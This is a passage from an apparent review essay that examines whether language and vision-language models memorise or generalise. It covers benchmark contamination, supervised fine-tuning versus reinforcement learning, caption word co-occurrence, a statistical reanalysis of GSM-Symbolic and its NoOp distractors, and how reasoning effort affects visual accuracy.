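A model that has memorised answers in one format may be unable to use them in another. Liu and Zhang tested this by giving the model four tasks for each image: answer a question, write a caption, propose a question of its own, and judge whether a given answer is correct. Another model graded the captions and the proposed questions.

Researchers contaminated two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL by training them on the questions and answers from RealWorldQA. The smaller model's accuracy on those questions rose from 58.8% to 96.2%, and the larger model's from 63.3% to 96.2%. The models' other skills stayed about the same or declined. The smaller model's captioning score fell from 88.5% to 85.2%, and its score for proposing questions fell from 70.8% to 63.4%.

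The larger model's score for judging answers barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.2%. A person who had learned the correct answer to nearly every question would have become better at recognising wrong ones. The model seems to have learned to produce the answers but not to use them for checking. Its recall therefore depended on the task, even though recall can still work when the wording changes, as in Singh's experiment.

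Liu and Zhang propose using the spread between the four scores as a sign of contamination, because a leak should raise one score more than the others. Their own results count against this measure. The standard deviation of the smaller model's scores rose from 11.1 to 11.8 points after the leak, but the larger model's fell from 13.3 to 10.3. Answering questions had been the larger model's weakest skill, so the leak brought that score closer to the others.

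The spread is even harder to interpret for finished models. On the MME benchmark, Qwen2-VL scored 88.3% for answering questions but only 59.6% for judging answers, and Liu and Zhang think memorisation could explain the gap. GPT-4.1 shows a different imbalance, with 77.4% for answering and 99.1% for captions. Such differences may only mean that some tasks are harder or more leniently graded than others.

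Writing new questions is a more direct way to find out what an overfitted model can still do. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested Phi-2, which was overfitted to the public arithmetic set GSM8k, on a new set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k. People wrote the new problems without help from language models and matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to GSM8k. The team carefully checked that the new problems were no harder. Phi-2 still solved more than half of them.

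When annotators saw four GSM8k problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8k, and so couldn't have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

Some later models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the public test, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that partial memorisation was one of several causes. Although Phi-2 was overfitted, it scored about as well on the new problems as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

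The best models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data better, not because the models reason well. Zhang and colleagues doubt this because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

### Imitating answers or earning rewards

Contamination is only one way training can make a model inflexible. It may also matter whether the model learns by imitating given answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning.

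Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same open model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In one task, a card game, the model saw four cards and had to combine their values into an equation that equals 24. In the other, it had to follow walking directions through street scenes. All copies of the model began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Some then continued with it, while others switched to reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing power. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each attempt and the model could revise it.

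The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities. They also changed the rules. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time.

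| Change in the test | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| Values of face cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (accuracy per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The first row of results tests changes to a card's colour, which don't affect the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at ignoring these changes, and reinforcement learning made it better. The two methods differed even more on direction words, where the model almost never followed the new instruction after supervised fine-tuning.

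Part of the difference was in perception. As reinforcement learning continued, the model got better at recognising the cards, while further supervised fine-tuning made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that it got worse because a written solution contains many more words of arithmetic than words that name the cards, so learning to imitate it mainly trains the arithmetic. If they are right, a training method can cause errors that look like poor visual perception.

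The study's title is too sweeping for its results, though. Supervised fine-tuning never worked well in the card game with images, even on the kind of cards it trained on, and ten more attempts with different settings didn't fix it. This makes the card results poor evidence about memorisation, because a model that hasn't learned a task also fails on variations of it. Reinforcement learning also failed completely in the text version of the card game when the team skipped the initial round of supervised fine-tuning, because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. When that initial round went on for too long, the model kept applying the old rule even after reinforcement learning.

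Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model could revise its answer. In the text version of the card game, it improved results under the changed rule by only 0.5 points when the model had one attempt, but by 6.0 points when it had ten.

### Is the training data to blame?

Two later studies argue that supervised fine-tuning did badly because of the examples researchers gave it.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute this failure to training prompts that never change. If every training example includes the sentence "a king counts as 10", the model can learn to answer correctly without using that sentence. They tested this with the text version of the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and were then tested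 with prompts that required numbers instead.

After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the puzzles with renamed commands. In a "fake" version of the test, the prompt specified numbers as the commands, but the scoring program accepted only the old words. Llama succeeded 90% of the time, close to its 92% on the original task. It could still solve the puzzles, but it failed the real renamed version because it kept using the old words. The success rate on the fake version in effect measures the model's bias toward the old commands.

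The remedy was to vary the prompts in training, with random words as commands and different values for the face cards. The team also tried adding step-by-step reasoning to the example answers. These are the success rates of the other model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Sokoban with numbers | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 23% | 6% |
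| Answers only, varied prompts | 89% | 71% | 7% |
| Answers with reasoning | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Answers with reasoning, varied prompts | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts effectively resolve failures on renamed commands, but Lin and colleagues go too far when they write that they resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues found. On the card rule that Chu and colleagues used, varied prompts alone raised success only from 6% to 7%, and the model needed examples with reasoning to do well. This is probably because the values 11, 12 and 13 never occurred in training, so the original test combined a new rule with unfamiliar numbers. The poor result was therefore only partly a failure to read the instructions.

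The results also don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The examples with reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the team had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have passed on what Qwen3-8B learned through reinforcement learning. Because these experiments used only text, they can't explain why supervised fine-tuning did worse on red cards or in new cities.

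Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, do test images, and their explanation is that reinforcement learning skips the hardest examples. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and the reward rₖ for attempt k counts only in comparison with the other attempts:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + δ)

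Aₖ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages attempt k, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If six attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aₖ is about +0.58 for each correct attempt and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every Aₖ is zero, so the model learns almost nothing from that question. Supervised fine-tuning instead makes the model imitate the given answer, even when that answer is very different from anything the model would have produced.

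To test this, the team sorted training images by how many of eight attempts the model got right, and used supervised fine-tuning on equally large groups of easy, medium and hard images. The task was to name the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. They then tested the models on new photographs of the same kind, on artistic renditions such as drawings, and on photographs selected to be misleading. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

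| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Artistic renditions | Misleading photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 78.26% | 57.32% | 41.13% |
| Easy (8 of 8 correct) | 79.22% | 59.37% | 42.16% |
| Medium | 85.52% | 58.67% | 42.49% |
| Hard (0 of 8 correct) | 85.34% | 43.25% | 34.93% |

Training on hard images helped with ordinary photographs about as much as training on images of medium difficulty, but it lowered accuracy on artistic renditions by 14 points. Hard images also changed the model's parameters more. The difficulty of the training images mattered much less in another task, finding the object that a phrase describes.

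The team then compared full training runs by their average score on four tests with unfamiliar material. Supervised fine-tuning on all examples scored 57.6%, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method) 59.5%, and supervised fine-tuning without the hard examples 61.1%. (The paper gives the last figure as 62.1%, but its four results average 61.1%.) Removing the hard examples was enough for supervised fine-tuning to match reinforcement learning here. The result is less clear when training updates all parameters. In that setting, the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.6% on artistic renditions after GRPO and 45.0% after supervised fine-tuning on medium-difficulty examples only.

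For the larger model, generalising better partly meant losing less of its original performance. It scored 57.3% on artistic renditions at the start and 51.4% after the full GRPO run, and even the best filtered version scored only 55.9%. Lu and colleagues also didn't repeat the card and navigation tasks, where the two methods differed by up to 67 points. Difficult examples may explain the gap of a few points that they measured, but may not explain one that large.

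Across these studies, a model can learn either to read a rule from its prompt or to apply a stored one, depending on its training. Varied training examples make it more likely to read the rule from the prompt. A fixed dataset can therefore teach a model to use information that isn't in the dataset, which weakens the argument that models must fail on changed questions because their training data is fixed.

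### How often a concept appears in the training data

The experiments so far control the data used in the last stages of training. Most researchers cannot afford to repeat pretraining with different data, but they can use open datasets to count how often a concept occurs and compare that count with a model's accuracy on the concept.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million images. Common words naturally form common pairs, so they used a measure that corrects for this, pointwise mutual information:

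PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

Here p(a) is the probability of word a, and p(a, b) is the probability that a and b appear together. Suppose "dog" occurs in 1% of captions and "leash" in 0.1%. If the words were independent, both would occur in 0.001% of captions. If they actually occur together in 0.05%, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 3.9. A negative PMI means that the words appear together less often than they would by chance.

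The researchers generated 200,000 pictures that each combined an object with something else, and tested whether CLIP, an image encoder that many open multimodal models use, could name the object. Its accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. CLIP was therefore worse at recognising a common object, such as a broom, when it appeared with something it is not usually seen with.

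Rare combinations might be harder for an image generator to draw. To reduce this problem, Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another object into real photographs, covering at most a tenth of the image. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but accuracy was still 10 points lower for the least familiar pairs than for the most familiar ones. An object unrelated to the question can therefore make the same photograph harder to recognise.

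Models built on CLIP also have this weakness. LLaVA-1.5 was 15 points less accurate on questions with the least familiar combinations of words, both in a test of reading text in images (correlation 0.70) and in a general test with open-ended questions (0.62). It was also more likely to answer "yes" when the words in a question often occur together. In the experiment with generated pictures, larger versions of CLIP reduced the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

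These results make it harder to separate weak perception from learned expectations. The five-legged puma example suggests that the encoder captures the legs but the language model defaults to four. In CLIP, familiar combinations already influence the encoder's output, before a language model receives it. The resulting error is a failure of perception caused by what the encoder learned in training.

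Other studies of CLIP had similar results. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that how often individual objects appear in the pretraining data predicts how well CLIP recognises them in combination. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) found that CLIP-type models generally did better on groups of concepts that captions mention more often.

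Captions also leave things out in a systematic way. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that people rarely write what is obvious or unimportant. They write "a group of cats" instead of counting six of them, and nobody adds that there are no parrots in the picture. The team searched the training data of several open models for words related to four skills, then checked samples by hand to estimate how many captions really describe such information:

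| Training data | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation | Order in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. On tests of the four skills, open models scored an average of 54 points lower than people, and using larger models or more data of the same kind didn't close the gap.

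This may explain why models give the usual number of legs instead of counting them. If captions seldom state how many legs an animal has, a model gets little practice counting them during training, but it still learns from general text that dogs have four.

The counts alone can't prove that a lack of such captions causes the weakness, because the models also differ in size, design and other training data. Kamath and colleagues showed that annotators mention numbers and positions more often when their instructions ask for such details, and that fine-tuning on less biased captions improves counting. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence than the counts because it comes from changing what a model was trained on.

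LAION, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 are from an earlier generation, and no outsider can repeat these counts for GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. But the pattern may not be limited to a single dataset. Qu and Xie also tested a LLaVA model with OpenAI's original CLIP encoder, whose training data is secret. The word counts from LAION predicted that model's accuracy about as well, with gaps of 10 and 13 points, probably because both datasets come from the web and the same combinations are common or rare in each. A developer who adds enough data from other sources could weaken that link.

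## When the drop comes from the test

Models can also score lower on changed questions because the new versions are harder or less clear than the originals, regardless of what the models learned in training. Researchers have argued about this most over a text-only test from 2024.

### School problems turned into templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8k, the public arithmetic set that Phi-2 had overfitted, into templates. Each template keeps the story and the solution steps but lets the names change and the numbers vary within set ranges. The team filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Most models did somewhat worse on these than on the 100 originals, and changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names.

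The team also made two sets of longer problems. One has extra clauses that require more steps to solve. The other, called NoOp (for "no operation"), has an extra clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

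| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | One irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Adding one irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, while adding two relevant ones lowered it by only 7, so the extra length can't be the main cause. Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. On this view, a model subtracts the small kiwis because similar clauses in its training problems required subtraction.

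None of these problems has a picture, but the study shapes the debate about multimodal models. In the usual three-part design, a language model does the reasoning after the encoder processes the image, so a weakness in handling changed word problems would carry over to questions with images. Many multimodal studies also make the same argument. They change a question, find a lower score, and attribute the drop to pattern matching. Kelly and colleagues cite GSM-Symbolic as one of the few earlier benchmarks that tested models on closely related versions of a question.

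### Why fifty versions are not fifty observations

Many of the drops on the template problems were only a few points, which could be chance. To test this, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 scores on the new sets with its score on the original problems, and found a significant difference for most of the models they checked. But they treated the original score as exact, even though it comes from only 100 answers. A model that solves 60% of such problems in general will typically score about five points above or below that on any particular 100. Generating more new versions doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of original problems.

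The 5,000 new problems also provide less information than 5,000 unrelated problems would. A model will probably solve most of the 50 versions of the kiwi story if it understands the story, and miss most of them if it doesn't. If a model solved either all or none of the versions of each template, its 5,000 answers would provide no more information than 100 answers, one per template. Researchers who treat the answers as independent will be far too confident in their results, and may mistake a quirk of a few templates for a general effect.

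An early critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, applied a test that allows for uncertainty in the scores on both the original and new problems. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. When the critique pooled seven models from different families, it found weak evidence of a general drop (p = 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

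Even the four significant results are doubtful. The original table gives two versions of Gemma 7B the same score on the new problems, 25.6%, and two versions of Llama 3 8B the same score, 74.6%. These look like copying errors, and they affect two of the four models. When another team reran the test, the base version of Gemma 7B dropped 0.3 points instead of 24, and the base version of Llama 3 8B lost 8 points instead of gaining 14.

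Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the critics had chosen the wrong model of reasoning. Someone who understands a problem, they argue, should solve every version in which only the names change, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a random event with a fixed chance of being correct. Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved, even though it always picked its most probable word. The point about consistency is fair, but it is not evidence of the drop in average accuracy that recall would cause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drop is not significant under the critics' assumptions.

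### A model of the dependence

The later rerun was by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, who tested 20 of the open models again and built the dependence between versions into their analysis. For each language model, they described the probability p of a correct answer as

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁V + uₜ

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so β₁ measures the effect of new versions. The random intercept, uₜ, is the same for all versions of template t and represents how easy that template is for the AI model. This is called a mixed-effects model because it combines an effect common to all problems (β₁) with effects that vary at random between templates (uₜ).

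The templates vary widely in difficulty. For Phi-2, the standard deviation of uₜ was about 2.5. If Phi-2 solved half the versions of an average template, it would solve about 92% of the versions of a template one standard deviation easier and 8% of the versions of a template one standard deviation harder.

To measure the uncertainty in β₁, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the equation to all the answers for those templates. They did this 2,000 times for each model and looked at how much β₁ varied. All versions of a template stay together in each draw, so they don't count as separate evidence. Kelly and colleagues resampled whole question families in the same way to get the margins of error for Humanity's First Exam.

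Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions at the usual 5% level, and none did significantly better. But 20 tests at that level would produce about one false alarm on average even if no model's performance had really changed. After a standard correction for this, Holm-Bonferroni, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

Długosz and colleagues conclude that the original claim about reasoning was premature, and I would not read more into the count than that.

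A model's accuracy may have dropped even if the result is not statistically significant. For Gemma 2 27B, the estimated odds of a correct answer on a new version were 0.58 times the odds on the original, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.81, so the data are consistent with either a large drop or a gain. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Such a consistent decline is hard to attribute to chance, but all the models took the same 100 original problems. If those happen to be easier than the new versions, every model's score will tend to fall.

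### Larger numbers in the new versions

The new versions do contain larger numbers. In one GSM8k problem, a child has 62 toys, and the answer is 14 bouncy balls. The template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can't generate the original problem. The ICLR Blogposts critics estimated how often a model would get all three calculations in this problem right. Phi-3.5-mini would succeed 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points that the model lost on the whole benchmark, though one template is a small basis for a general claim. For Llama 3 8B, the same change made a difference of less than one point.

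Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written in digits in the two sets. At the size where the two distributions differed most, the share of numbers up to that size was 12 percentage points higher in the original problems than in the new ones (a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.12). Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

To see how much this matters, Długosz and colleagues added a term for the size of the numbers:

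log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁V + β₂γ + uₜ

Here γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the problem, minus the average sum over all problems. The sum is 3.4 for a problem with the numbers 44 and 58, and 5.4 for one with 440 and 580. If larger numbers cause the drop, β₂ should be negative and β₁ should move towards zero.

The table shows the eight models with a significant drop. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high for a new version as for the original problem from the same template.

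| Model | Original | New versions | Odds ratio (p) | Odds ratio allowing for number size (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
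| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |

After adjusting for number size, the effect is no longer statistically significant for the last four models, and Długosz and colleagues say that number size accounts for half of the cases. This overstates its role. The adjustment removes about half of the effect (measured in log-odds) for Phi-3.5-mini, but only about a fifth for the two older Gemma models. The Gemma results were already close to the 5% threshold, so a small change was enough to make them non-significant.

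The first four models still show an effect that number size doesn't explain, although only Phi-2's remains significant after correction for multiple tests. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues find no better explanation than learned patterns. Both models showed a significant drop only with the original prompt, which includes eight standard worked examples, but not when the team reworded the solutions in those examples.

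Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model had to write a short Python program, which a computer then ran. With the simpler of two such prompts, it scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the new versions. Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign of weak arithmetic, since the computer does the calculations. But the model may also have memorised solutions written in ordinary English, which would help it less when writing code. That would fit Liu and Zhang's finding that recall can depend on the task.

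These results are weak evidence about current systems, because all 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 27 billion parameters. The rerun's scores also differed from the original study's by up to 22 points on the original problems and 27 on the new versions, perhaps because the developers had updated the models or because the prompts differed slightly.

### Is the added clause really irrelevant?

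Statistics alone can't explain the NoOp results, because all 25 models in the ICLR Blogposts analysis did significantly worse on NoOp than on the original problems. The answer key is correct only if the added clauses are irrelevant, which remains an open question.

People usually mention a fact because it matters, so someone who hears that five kiwis were unusually small may wonder whether they should count. In another NoOp problem, a customer buys ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The two OpenAI models that Mirzadeh and colleagues quote left out the donated items, which is wrong according to the answer key, but the word "if" suggests that the donation should affect the answer. A third problem asks what Liam should pay now and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. There, o1-preview was plainly wrong to calculate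 last year's prices.

A replication in March 2026 tried to separate the two kinds of clause. Apple had not released the NoOp problems, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new distracting clause for each of 1,000 template problems, which produced 945 usable problems. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the full set and found about as large a drop as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 (12%) passed. For example, a clause about a discount on purchases larger than the one in the problem passed, but a clause saying that officials had later changed some three-point baskets to two-pointers failed. On the 117 problems, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

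This suggests that ambiguity caused most of the drop on the full set, but the replication has several weaknesses. It covers only three models, and because it uses new clauses, it can't show how many of the original ones were ambiguous. Even a model that made no errors on the 117 problems could have a true error rate of up to about 2.5%. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, and the two auditors' agreement was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, the drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Claude kept, which makes the result more convincing.

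The more serious problem is that language models did the auditing. If such models tend to treat irrelevant facts as relevant, an auditor with this weakness will label irrelevant clauses ambiguous and remove the problems that would expose the same weakness in other models. The clauses that remain may be the ones that are easy to ignore. Human solvers who haven't seen the answer key, like those Kelly and colleagues used for their seed questions, would be a better check.

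Evidence also suggests that examples don't fix the problem, at least for older models. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight NoOp problems into the prompt, with solutions that ignored the extra clause. A model that had only misjudged what the questioner wanted should have improved. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM*, rebuilt the test with more human control. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one that was plausible but irrelevant to the answer. They also wrote a control clause of about the same length, with the same number in a harmless description. Llama-3.3-70B still gave 720 wrong answers, across 37 templates, in which its reasoning used a number that appeared only in the added clause. In 346 cases, it solved the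 problem with the control clause but failed with the distracting one, so neither the length nor the number itself caused those failures.

Both explanations predict the remaining possibility, that the meaning of the clause causes the errors. A model might subtract the small kiwis because it has learned to turn such phrases into subtractions, or because it reasonably assumes that the questioner mentioned them for a purpose. The second explanation is less likely because the researchers judged the clauses irrelevant, but other readers might disagree with that judgement. Llama-3.3-70B also dates from 2024, so these failures are compatible with the small drops the replication found in newer models.

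### The same problems in edited images

Editing an image can cause more kinds of problems than adding a clause to a question. The edit can make the question ambiguous, for example if an added leg could pass for a tail. It can make the question harder if the new detail is smaller, partly hidden or part of a larger count. The edit can also look artificial, with distorted edges or lighting that doesn't match. A model that treats such a detail as a drawing error may answer with what the picture was probably supposed to show, much as a reader corrects an obvious misprint. A researcher would count that familiar answer as a learned expectation overriding the image.

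In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built Distract-Bench, the closest image counterpart of NoOp. They started with 800 questions from three public benchmarks and added something true but irrelevant to each image, such as an extra label or object. People wrote the first 100 examples, and GPT-5.5 and an image generator produced the rest. Human reviewers then checked every edited image and kept 506, rejecting more than a third even though the instructions asked for changes that would not affect the answer.

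On the images that passed, accuracy still fell:

| Model | Original images | With distractor | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |

These drops are far smaller than those on the original NoOp problems, though the questions are too different for a direct comparison. GPT-5 answered 18 fewer of the 506 questions correctly. The distractor probably caused part of this drop, since GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and only 9.1% of its correct ones.

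Distract-Bench has no counterpart to Qu and Gomes's control clause. An image generator may slightly redraw the rest of a picture when it adds an object. If this blurs a digit in a chart, a model could answer incorrectly even if the distractor had no effect on it. Human reviewers can miss such changes. Using the same generator to add something neutral to the same images would measure this side effect, and only the further drop in accuracy with a distracting addition would be attributed to the model.

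Human accuracy is a good check on whether altered pictures are ambiguous, but a weaker check on whether they are harder for models. In *CounterCount*, human viewers did almost as well on the altered pictures as on the ordinary ones, so unclear pictures can't explain the models' much larger drop. But people can easily count either two ears or four, while four may be harder for a model that struggles with larger counts. A fair comparison therefore needs altered and ordinary pictures with the same true count, just as a fair version of GSM-Symbolic would need numbers of the same size.

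## Whether step-by-step reasoning follows the context

If a model reasons from the question and image it is given, its reasoning chain should include the changed detail, and its answer should change accordingly. Longer reasoning should also recover some of the accuracy lost to an edit, because the model has more chances to detect the change and correct mistakes. It should help little if the model is retrieving a stored answer.

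### More reasoning helps with text more than with images

Kelly and colleagues ran the 18 models in Humanity's First Exam at low reasoning effort as well as at the highest setting. The questions stayed the same, so only the amount of reasoning differed. These are some of the strict whole-family scores (all sixteen attempts correct):

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms: low effort | Highest effort | Vision: low effort | Highest effort |
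|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.8% | 87.0% | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |

At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 29 tokens of reasoning instead of 6,616. Its score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and algorithms but only 3.1 on vision. Across all 18 models, the highest effort raised scores by an average of 23 points in mathematics and algorithms and just under 4 in vision. The gain was 28.5 points on questions about following strict instructions, but only 1.9 on counting objects.

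The results for mathematics are good evidence that writing out the steps helps Carbon reach its answers. If Carbon had been retrieving answers or relying on quick associations, it would have lost little when it stopped writing them out. The strict score exaggerates the effect, though. Over the whole exam, Carbon's accuracy on single attempts fell only from 95.6% to 90.9%.

In vision, eight of the 18 models scored lower at the highest effort than at low effort, mostly by small amounts. The two largest changes in the table, a 14-point loss for Hydrogen and a 20-point gain for Sonnet 5.5, are hard to interpret because there are only 51 vision families and each of these scores has a margin of error of about 13 points.

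Some models need a little reasoning to use an image well. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with no reasoning, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort. Argon, by contrast, matched its high-effort vision score at low effort, where it wrote no reasoning.

We'd expect step-by-step reasoning to bring only small gains in vision if the main problem arises before the reasoning begins, since reasoning can't restore a detail that the image encoder has lost. A learned expectation could have the same effect if it shapes the model's first reading of the image and later steps build on it. The small gains fit both explanations, but they make faulty reasoning an unlikely cause of most visual errors.

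### Does longer reasoning cause errors?

In 2025, Vo and colleagues tested models on altered pictures, such as five-legged dogs. On a subset of their questions, average accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still, a decline they call "overthinking".

But reasoning length was not controlled, and the models probably wrote more on harder questions. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens per question about dogs and gets 60% right, but writes 5,000 per question about Go boards and gets 10% right. Accuracy falls as length rises, even if shorter reasoning about Go boards would not correct any answers. Mistakes can also make the reasoning longer, since a model may keep counting when its first two counts disagree. The correlation is therefore compatible with longer reasoning being harmful, useless or somewhat helpful.

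Testing whether longer reasoning hurts accuracy requires varying the amount of reasoning on the same questions, as Kelly and colleagues did. On average, more reasoning effort slightly improved vision scores. Switching reasoning on also helped slightly in the CounterCount tests on altered pictures. Neither experiment used Vo and colleagues' questions, so overthinking may still occur on those. The length of a model's reasoning is also a poor predictor of whether more effort helps. Hydrogen and Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the longest chains in Humanity's First Exam, at more than 13,000 tokens each. Compared with low effort, Hydrogen lost 14 points on vision, while Haiku gained 21.

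### Images that stop a model from reasoning

A model can also fail on an image because it answers without reasoning first. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same problems as text and as pictures of black text on a white background. On GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% as text and 30.7% as pictures. Its responses averaged 617 characters for text and 32 for pictures, so with pictures it was mostly stating an answer without any working.

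Qwen3-VL-8B could read the pictures, so its errors don't appear to be a perception problem. When the researchers had it transcribe the pictures and then gave it the transcripts as new questions, it solved 94.8% of them.

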